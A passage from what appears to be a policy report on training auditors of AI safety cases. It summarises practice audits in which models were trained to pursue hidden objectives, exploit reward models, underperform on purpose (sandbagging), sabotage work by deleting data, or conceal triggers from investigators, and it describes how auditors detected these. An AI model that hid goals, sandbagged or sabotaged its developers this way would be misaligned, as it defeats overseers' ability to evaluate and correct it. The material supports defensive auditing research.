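How managers treat doubts that aren't confirmed may matter even more in AI review. Further work on a suspicious sale usually ends with either a misstatement or an innocent explanation, whereas further tests of a model may leave a doubt unresolved. METR's question about pressure on Claude's chain of thought led Anthropic to correct its answer, but the question would have been just as good if the first answer had been right. If managers credited only confirmed doubts, few reviewers would get credit, but crediting every doubt would encourage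 long lists of unfounded ones. A second reviewer could avoid both problems by grading each doubt on the evidence available when somebody raised it, before anyone knows what the investigation found.

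## Practice audits of AI models with a known hidden goal

In a practice audit, often called an auditing game, one group (the red team) trains an AI model to have a hidden goal or habit. Another group (the blue team) investigates the model without knowing what the red team did, and reports what it thinks is wrong. The organisers know what was planted, so they can score the report. This gives auditors feedback that real safety reviews lack, where even further tests may never settle whether a reviewer's doubt was justified. Students who attack each other's programs get similar feedback, but a language model can also give false answers to the people examining it.

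### Four teams and one hidden objective

Marks and colleagues (2025) proposed these practice audits as a check on AI audits in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to get higher scores by exploiting faults in its reward model, the program that scores its answers during training. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a public copy in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Both models conceal this aim. In one example, the copy explained photosynthesis and then recommended documentaries, because it had learned that reward models favour answers with recommendations.

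*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that investigated the original model found its hidden goal. That is encouraging, but with only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. The game also included no harmless models, so it could not measure how often teams raise false alarms.

The model sometimes revealed information about the scoring faults when asked to write as somebody else. It did so in 1.2% of samples when it had to write the user's next message, and in 11.4% when it had to continue a description of an AI assistant. Both techniques almost always failed on the public copy, so an auditor who had learned them on the original would have had little success with the copy, even though it had the same hidden objective. Examining the copy's internal activity looked more promising, because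 one pattern appeared whenever the copy exploited a scoring fault. But nobody ran a game with the copy, so it is unclear whether a blue team would have noticed or understood the pattern.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single AI agent found the objective in 13% of attempts at the original game and tended to fixate on its early guesses. When Anthropic ran many agents at once and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agents, so these figures may overstate the agents' ability. The agents succeeded mainly by using tools to examine the model's internal activity and search its training data. An outside reviewer can't use either tool unless the developer allows it.

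### Models that underperform on purpose

The safety case for Heron, the imaginary coding model, would not hold if Heron had failed its tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors at the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners could detect it. The red team submitted five models. Two performed below their ability on some tests, which the organisers could prove because they knew how to unlock the full ability. The other three were harmless, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion.

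The blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours for the first round. They could read the models' answers, vary the prompts and measure internal activity. In the second round they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models further. For each model, they stated the probability that it was underperforming on purpose:

| Model | Truth | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
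| Cedar | Underperformed on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

In the first round, the team caught one of the two underperforming models and wrongly accused all three harmless ones. It wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was the other underperforming model. In the second round, the team caught Cedar but missed the other underperforming model, and it wrongly accused two of the three harmless ones.

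The team's Brier score, on the scale used for Ada, Bram and Chen, was 0.63 in the first round and 0.45 in the second. Answering 50% for every model would have scored 0.25. The researchers think the team probably exaggerated its probabilities. The rules encouraged this, because an accusation counted towards a win only at 90% or more. A trainer who wants honest probabilities would do better to grade them by Brier score.

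Even the correct accusation in the first round was partly luck. The team was 92% sure that Oak was underperforming on general reasoning questions, where it was doing its best, but only 75% sure about the hacking tasks, where it was holding back.

The same people examined the same models in both rounds and learned nothing about their results in between, so their improvement came from the new access and the extra time. The most useful new method was to train a model on a single correct answer to a test question and see whether its score jumped. The training restored the full ability of both underperforming models, although the team had time to try it on only one of them in the relevant tests. It sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too, so it was better at removing underperformance than at detecting it. Heron's reviewers could ask the company to train the model this way before repeating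 the simulated attacks.

Skill probably mattered as well. The team did not get round to training Yew, or to training Oak on the hacking tasks. Taylor and colleagues later found that doing so would probably have corrected both mistakes. The team also put too little trust in measurements of internal activity that would have somewhat improved its first-round predictions. A course might teach auditors which test to run first and how far to trust a tool. However, the researchers discovered all this after learning the answers, when it was much easier to see what the team should have done.

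### Two hours with an expert

In January 2026 Anthropic published a practice audit of five models (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). Three had been trained to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and two were harmless. An AI agent held about 2,100 test conversations. Sam Bowman, a co-author who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs. Bowman classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right about 3% of the time.

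The AI agent's report identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of conversations, many of which contained milder misbehaviour. Bowman found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores, whereas the Nimrod's reviewers signed without reading the reports. No beginner read the same conversations, so it's unclear from the game how much Bowman's experience helped.

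It also leaves open METR's main doubt about Anthropic's audits, whether they would catch a model that hides its goals. Treutlein and colleagues did not train their saboteurs to hide, whereas the red team in the sandbagging game was trying to win. So the difference between five correct answers out of five and one or two out of five is probably due more to the models than to the auditors.

### Having a tool and using it well

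*AuditBench* is a standard set of 56 test models, all built from one base model. Each has one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues varied how they planted each habit and how they trained the model not to confess it. They had an AI investigator examine every model 16 times with each set of tools. The investigator could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was correct.

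| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| One of three special ways of prompting the model | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same, with another AI supplying a variety of prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Results from a separate auditing agent | 30.9% |
| A method meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The prompting methods did not help until another AI applied them. When the investigator had to apply them itself, it did not use one of the three methods at all in two-thirds of the runs where that method was available. The method meant to make models honest often made them admit to faults they did not have, which led the investigator to follow false leads.

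Investigators that read the other agent's results questioned the model about a third as often as those that didn't, and half of them used their questions to check that agent's suspicions. Human reviewers might react the same way to a developer's list of weaknesses, which is a reason to follow the advice of Barrett's team and look for weak points before reading the list.

Sometimes the investigator had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model became steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation. The other agent's results showed this clearly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

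The average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, and tools that helped on easier models often made results worse on harder ones. Auditors who practised on only one type could learn methods that fail on others. The scoring is also flawed for training because every model has a planted habit and wrong guesses aren't penalised, so auditors are rewarded for listing many suspicions.

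In 2026, the trading firm Jane Street ran a public contest that posed a similar problem. It released three models that behaved very differently when someone used a hidden trigger, plus an easier warm-up model. tushard reports in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* that about 15 people solved the warm-up and three solved the first model, but nobody fully solved the other two. We can't calculate a success rate from these figures without the number of entrants.

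Jane Street also reported false alarms, and tushard describes how easily they arise. One strange response from the second model looked like the answer until the same prompt produced it in the first model too. Trying a promising prompt on another model and changing one detail at a time are simple habits that a trainer could teach. Access to the models' internals also mattered. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, a contestant's write-up, describes making progress on some of the models by examining their internals after prompting had failed, and notes that an average user couldn't run models so large. *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* reports that one type of method always identified the compromised model in a small game with image-recognition models, but with hints from the red team.

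### Checking a research claim

In the exercise closest to reviewing a safety case, auditors received a machine-learning paper and its code. *Research sabotage in ML codebases* describes nine such projects, each with an honest version and one or two versions altered to change the main finding. Auditors had an even chance of receiving an altered version. They stated the probability that their version was altered and proposed up to five corrections. The human auditors had two hours, an AI system's report on the same project and further help from AI.

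| | Humans with AI help | Best AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| First correction was right | 38% | 42% |
| One of the five corrections was right | 54% | 53% |

The discrimination figure is the chance that a randomly chosen altered project received a higher probability than a randomly chosen honest one. If impressions follow bell curves of equal width, a figure of 0.68 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.66, and a figure of 0.77 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.04. AI developers have since released stronger models, so the best AI auditors may do better now.

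The human auditors usually put the probability of sabotage above 50%, though only half of the projects had been altered. Real research code contains accidental bugs and odd choices, and the auditors often couldn't tell these from sabotage. Reviewers of safety cases have similar difficulty judging which gaps matter.

The auditors also used the probability scale differently, which lowered their combined score. Suppose one auditor gives 60% to an honest project and 80% to an altered one, while another gives 20% and 40%. Each auditor ranks the two projects correctly. But the second gives the altered project a lower probability than the first gives the honest one, so only three of the four possible comparisons are correct and the combined score is 0.75. Calibration practice could fix this without making anybody better at finding flaws. That would help an organisation that compares probabilities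 from different reviewers, because it might otherwise investigate the wrong case first.

### Whether auditors improve with practice

None of these exercises compared trained auditors with untrained ones or measured whether the same people improved over a series of comparable games. The sandbagging team did play a trial game first, with 40 person-hours and five simpler models, and missed one of the two that were underperforming. It learned its results before the main game but still did badly in it. The red team had made only a token effort in the trial, so this isn't evidence that practice fails.

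Anthropic explains that such measurements are difficult because human auditors vary in skill, there are too few experts for reliable statistics, and nobody can replay a game after learning the answer. AI agents can start afresh any number of times, so researchers can measure a tool's value by giving it to some agents and not others. They can't measure the value of a course for people that way. The agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't, such as losing track of a long investigation.

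The evidence on tools and access is therefore better than the evidence on skill. More access helped the sandbagging team, and better-organised tools helped the AI investigator. But both ignored or misread useful evidence, so skill may matter too. A collection like *AuditBench* removes one obstacle, since auditors can practise on some hidden habits and be tested on others.

### Planted goals, natural goals and written arguments

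A planted goal may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their narrow training may leave traces that a natural goal would not. Taylor and colleagues note that their red team directly trained models to underperform, as a malicious developer might, which may make the behaviour harder to detect than an accidental fault. They also think that their models' full abilities may be easier to restore than those of a model that underperforms because of its own goals. The success rates in these practice audits are therefore a poor guide to how often auditors would find a real hidden goal.

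Hidden faults are also probably much more common in practice audits than in ordinary work. People who train only on these audits could come to expect faults far too often, as could financial auditors who train only on cases that contain a misstatement.

The largest difference from safety case review is that a blue team questions a model and collects its own evidence, while a reviewer has to judge whether someone else's evidence supports a written conclusion, sometimes without access to the model. Many of the faults that Barrett's team found in DeepMind's safety case were in the argument. Even a perfect audit of Gemini 2.5 Pro would not have revealed that DeepMind had left "severe harm" undefined, or that an employee's mistake could cause a disaster without scheming by the model. To practise finding faults like these, reviewers would need written safety cases with deliberately planted flaws.

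## A training programme the evidence supports, and a trial to test it

Today an auditor can examine an AI developer without having practised on a written safety case with planted flaws. The EU's code of practice specifies degrees and experience, California has until 2028 to write its criteria, and New York dropped an audit requirement before its law took effect. Experiments in other fields support a fairly simple course for reviewers, and a trial with about a hundred people could test whether it works.

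### What the rules ask of auditors

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice as a way of complying with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires the teams that test a model to have suitable expertise. A member could show this with a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, a recognised test method of their own, or three years' work in the field. In most cases, developers must also use independent outside evaluators who know the risk well and have experience of testing models. A developer that searches early and finds nobody qualified may go ahead without them, but must allow for the extra uncertainty. These qualifications don't apply to people who judge whether the developer's written argument holds.

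California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider whether an applicant employs people with "sufficient technical expertise", which the law does not define. Developers do not have to hire one of these organisations.

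The second law sets up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered people from carrying out "covered" audits after that. The official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists rules on independence, such as a ban on seeking a job with the company during the audit, but no test of competence. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), a covered audit assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a review of whether a safety case proves its conclusion may not count as one.

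New York originally planned to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with its RAISE Act. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that legislators removed this requirement in an amendment. Developers must still disclose to what extent outside evaluators helped assess their models. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

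### What reformers propose

*Frontier AI Auditing* calls for an accreditation scheme. Its basic tier would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and auditors could add endorsements in subjects such as biosecurity. A body modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects American financial auditors, would oversee the scheme and might have a second auditor repeat some audits. The paper also suggests measuring whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. That would expose careless or eccentric auditors, but not shared mistakes, such as when three organisations agreed that the Nimrod was safe. The scheme would also need cases with known answers to catch those.

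The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, lists in more detail what a reviewer of safety cases needs: expertise in the risk, experience with structured safety arguments, enough independence to challenge assumptions, and the ability to spot problems that arise between parts of a system and anticipate how somebody might exploit it. The Forum thinks that people who combine deep knowledge of AI with expertise in biosecurity or cybersecurity are rare and need dedicated training, but does not set out a course.

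A narrower proposal is for outsiders to check whether a company follows its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) rates six kinds of firm that could do this:

| Kind of firm | Knowledge of AI | Risk management | Experience of compliance reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI evaluation firms, such as METR | High | Medium | Low |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Medium |
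| Big Four accounting firms | Low | High | High |
| Security audit firms | Low | High | Medium |
| Consulting firms | Low | High | Low |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium |

No kind of firm rates highly on all three, so the paper suggests that a company might use several reviewers. The ratings are its authors' judgments from May 2025, and METR has since gained a lot of experience reviewing developers' arguments. The ratings still suggest that a single syllabus would waste many people's time. An accountant has to learn how a model might hide an ability, while a model evaluator may never have analysed a long safety argument.

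### A course in five parts

Nobody has tested any of the following parts in a controlled trial with reviewers of AI safety cases, so none is graded "strong". "Moderate" means that good evidence from a different task supports the part, and "weak" means that the evidence is limited or indirect.

| Part | Best support | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | The more experienced members of Barrett's six-person team noticed more doubts | Weak |
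| Practice on cases with seeded flaws, scored promptly | Bishop and colleagues' students became harsher on flawed arguments but hardly any harsher on sound ones | Moderate |
| Short probability training | The Good Judgment Project's course of under an hour made forecasters more accurate in all four years | Moderate |
| Independent first readings | AI investigators in *AuditBench* asked far fewer questions of their own after seeing another agent's results | Weak |
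| Several reviewers per case | Averaging British analysts' corrected probabilities cut their error from 0.15 to 0.09 | Moderate |

**Domain knowledge.** A short test at the start would show what knowledge each trainee lacks. Model evaluators could learn the four-stage review procedure devised by Tim Kelly, the York safety researcher. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes it. The reviewer identifies the argument, checks its form, decides whether it contains enough detail to be judged, and only then criticises it. Kelly warned that reviewers who struggle to find the argument in the documents may comment mainly on presentation. The safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents, so reviewers should practise on at least one long case as well as on short extracts.

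**Practice with seeded flaws.** This part deserves most of the hours. The trainer writes each extract in two versions, one sound and one with a planted flaw, and gives each reviewer only one of them. The Frontier Model Forum lists four common reasoning flaws that would make good seeds. In the safety case for Heron, the imaginary coding model, they might look like this:

| Reasoning flaw | Flawed version | Sound version |
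|---|---|---|
| Treating a lack of evidence as evidence of safety | No tester reported that Heron hid an ability, but no test looked for this | Testers tried to draw out hidden abilities by training Heron on correct answers, and its scores did not rise |
| Selecting favourable evidence | The summary leaves out 12 simulated attacks that an appendix mentions | The summary covers every attack in the appendix |
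| Arguing in a circle | The simulated network must be realistic because Heron failed to break into it | Hospital security staff compared the simulated network with real ones |
| Underestimating attackers | An unskilled attacker would not think of using a second program | Testers gave unskilled people other programs, and they still failed |

The trainer should give the answer soon after each judgment. Morewedge's games, which included practice and feedback, reduced bias more than videos on the same subjects. Analysts trained in ACH were much better at recognising useful evidence, so reviewers could also fill in its evidence table, without adding up the scores.

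Sound extracts should outnumber flawed ones in at least some sessions, because the people who checked research code for sabotage suspected it too often. An extract should count as sound if its evidence supports one particular claim, since every whole safety case for a frontier model will have gaps. Reviewers will sometimes find a real flaw that the trainer did not plant. A panel that doesn't know who raised the doubt should decide whether to add it to the answer key. Otherwise, the best reviewers will be penalised for finding flaws the trainer missed.

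**Probability training.** The political forecasters' course needs only small changes. Reviewers would learn to start from similar past cases and extend trends, with a warning that forecasters who did this have often underestimated AI's test scores. Reviewers would then state probabilities for every practice extract and for facts that will soon be known, such as Heron's next score on a hacking test.

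**Independent readings and several reviewers.** These are working rules more than lessons, and an organisation could adopt them immediately. Three reviewers each write down their doubts and a probability before seeing the developer's list of weaknesses or one another's notes. They then discuss the case, revise their probabilities and average them. The organisation should keep the original probabilities to check whether discussion improved the reviewers' judgment or only made them agree.

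A debiasing game would be a reasonable addition. Students in Paris who had played one were less likely to choose the disastrous race, though perhaps only because the game had made them more cautious.

### Outside auditors and laboratory staff

Outside auditors know less about the system and see mostly what the company shows them. They need extra practice comparing summaries with the original records and working out how the company might have chosen its evidence. Audit managers who first considered how a client could hide a fraud made better plans for finding it.

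Reviewers also need to know how to interview. According to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, employees may hold back because they fear retaliation, worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement, or believe that speaking up will change nothing. A group can also be dishonest together when all its members gain, as an AI company's staff may when a model goes on sale, according to the same paper. Private interviews and anonymous surveys could help. A reviewer could practise by interviewing an actor who knows about a planted flaw and mentions it only when asked the right question.

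No course will remove an auditor's wish to keep a client. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that payment should not depend on the findings and that lead auditors should own no shares in the company. California's SB 813 lets the company pay its assessor but likewise forbids tying payment to the result. An auditor paid a flat fee may still hope for next year's contract, so *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends research into having someone other than the company pay auditors.

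Laboratory staff, by contrast, already know how the company trains and tests its models, so they can skip much of the first part of the course. But they have to criticise colleagues, and a premortem would give them a chance to do so. In Gallop's experiment, teams that used one identified more high-quality risks than teams that brainstormed. Laboratory managers need training too, or the reviewers may soon learn to keep quiet. The managers could start with Brown and Millar's exercise of imagining themselves in a junior's position, which made audit supervisors' evaluations fairer.

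Even well-trained staff could not replace outsiders. *Frontier AI Auditing* says a company's internal auditors are too dependent on it to provide credible assurance on their own. But internal auditors can catch problems early, when the company can fix them easily, and the company can give them access that it would refuse to anyone else.

### Language models as reviewers

An organisation short of reviewers will be tempted to use a language model, which can read 500 pages in minutes. In the most direct test so far, Yu and colleagues had four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) review four safety and security cases from medicine, car making and computing. Each model judged every case on four criteria, with three styles of instruction and five repetitions, giving 960 reviews. The test did not measure accuracy, because the researchers had no agreed list of the faults in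 these cases and could not calculate how many faults the models caught or how many they invented. Instead, one of the researchers rated each review for how informative, coherent and useful it was.

The models did fairly well on these ratings when given detailed instructions. DeepSeek-R1 found that the safety case for a drug pump gave no support for its claim that the designers had dealt with the danger of an overdose. But all four models' reviews sometimes included fabrications, such as citations of parts of the argument that did not exist. The researchers concluded that people still have to refine the models' reviews.

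The models also rated the quality of the cases differently. Yu and colleagues measured agreement between the ratings with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. The disagreement was probably smaller than these values suggest, because the measure counts a 2 and a 3 on the five-point scale as a complete disagreement, and most of the average ratings were close to 3. Still, an organisation that relied on one model's rating could easily have got a different rating from another model.

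The closest accuracy figures come from the research sabotage exercise. The best AI system scored 0.77 for discrimination, where 0.5 is guessing, and people with AI help scored 0.68. This is a reason to take AI reviewers seriously, though finding an altered line of code differs from noticing that a safety case never defines "severe harm". AI developers have also released far stronger models since Yu's experiment, so its results are a poor guide to what a model could do now.

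A sensible rule for now is to have a model read the case only after the human reviewers have written down their own doubts, so that it may add to their first reading but can't narrow it. The reviewers should check each of the model's objections against the document, since a confident objection to a paragraph that doesn't exist can waste their time.

### A randomised trial

A trial would need to show whether the course makes reviewers better at telling flawed arguments from sound ones, and whether the gain lasts. It could work as follows:

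1. The organisers write 40 pairs of extracts from safety cases. Each pair has a sound version and a version with one serious seeded flaw. Independent experts check both.
2. They recruit reviewers and randomly assign half of them to the course. The other half spend the same number of hours reading published safety cases without feedback, and take the course after the trial.
3. Each reviewer judges 20 extracts, ten flawed and ten sound, and never sees both versions of a pair. For each extract, the reviewer accepts or rejects the claim, states the probability that it contains a serious flaw, and says what the flaw is.
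4. Graders who don't know which group a reviewer was in mark the answers.
5. Six months later, everyone judges 20 new extracts. Half of these concern a kind of model that the course never mentioned.

The comparison group matters because reviewers might improve just by spending two days thinking about safety cases. Both groups should get the same instructions on how strict to be and how many flaws to expect, or the trial would partly measure the effect of different instructions.

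A flaw counts as caught only if the reviewer rejects the extract for the right reason. Rejecting a sound extract counts as a false alarm. Each reviewer's probabilities give a Brier score and show whether the reviewer is overconfident or underconfident. The final test measures both lasting gains and transfer.

The trial could also answer other questions with little extra work. The organisers could average the probabilities given by three reviewers at a time to see how much accuracy a second and third reviewer add. They could also give the extracts to several language models, which would supply the accuracy figures that Yu's team could not calculate. But to test whether reviewers should write down their doubts before a discussion, the organisers would have to recruit many more people and assign whole teams at random.

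### How many reviewers it would take

The following calculation is an illustration, because nobody knows how many flaws an untrained reviewer would catch. Suppose it is 40%, and the organisers want to be able to detect a rise to 55%. They accept a 5% risk of seeing an effect where there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. If p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions, the number of independent judgments needed in each group is

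n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the 5% and the 80%. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2475) / 0.0225, or about 170.

But ten judgments by one reviewer are not independent, since some reviewers will tend to catch more flaws than others. If each reviewer judges m flaws and the correlation between a reviewer's judgments is r, the number of judgments needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With ten flaws and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so each group needs 476 judgments, or about 48 reviewers.

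Other assumptions change the answer considerably:

| Assumptions | Reviewers per group |
|---|---|
| As above | 48 |
| Correlation of 0.1 | 33 |
| Correlation of 0.4 | 79 |
| 20 flaws per reviewer | 41 |
| A rise from 40% to 50% | 108 |

Doubling the number of flaws doubles everyone's work but reduces the number of reviewers needed by only seven per group. The organisers would do better to recruit more reviewers, and could run a small pilot first to estimate the correlation.

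A trial of this size might still miss the most important result, an improvement in reviewers' ability to tell flawed extracts from sound ones. Suppose that untrained reviewers reject 20% of the sound extracts. If trained reviewers caught 55% of the flaws but rejected 32% of the sound extracts, d′ would be about 0.59 in both groups, and the course would only have made people more suspicious. If false alarms stayed at 20%, d′ would rise to about 0.97. With 48 reviewers per group, the chance of detecting that rise is only about 45%, and raising it to 80% would take about 110 per group. Both figures assume that a reviewer's hits and false alarms vary independently. Some people are stricter than others about everything, which should reduce the number of reviewers needed, as should using their stated probabilities instead of simple verdicts. An organisation that can afford only 96 reviewers should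 still treat the first trial as a test of whether trained reviewers catch more flaws, and be careful about claiming more.

Some people will also fail to return after six months. If a fifth of participants drop out, the organisers need to start with 60 per group to finish with 48.

Finding even 120 experienced reviewers of AI safety cases may be impossible. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests training academic researchers, including graduate students, as auditors, and they would be the obvious recruits. Their results might not apply to experienced professionals, who reacted differently from students in Brazel's experiments on rewards. The organisers should include as many working auditors and laboratory staff as they can, and divide each kind of participant evenly between the two groups.

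A trial that began by spring 2027 could produce its six-month results before California's deadline of 1 January 2028. SB 813 requires applicants to submit qualifications that demonstrate their competence, and the state agency could then ask for scores on practice cases as well as degrees and years of experience.
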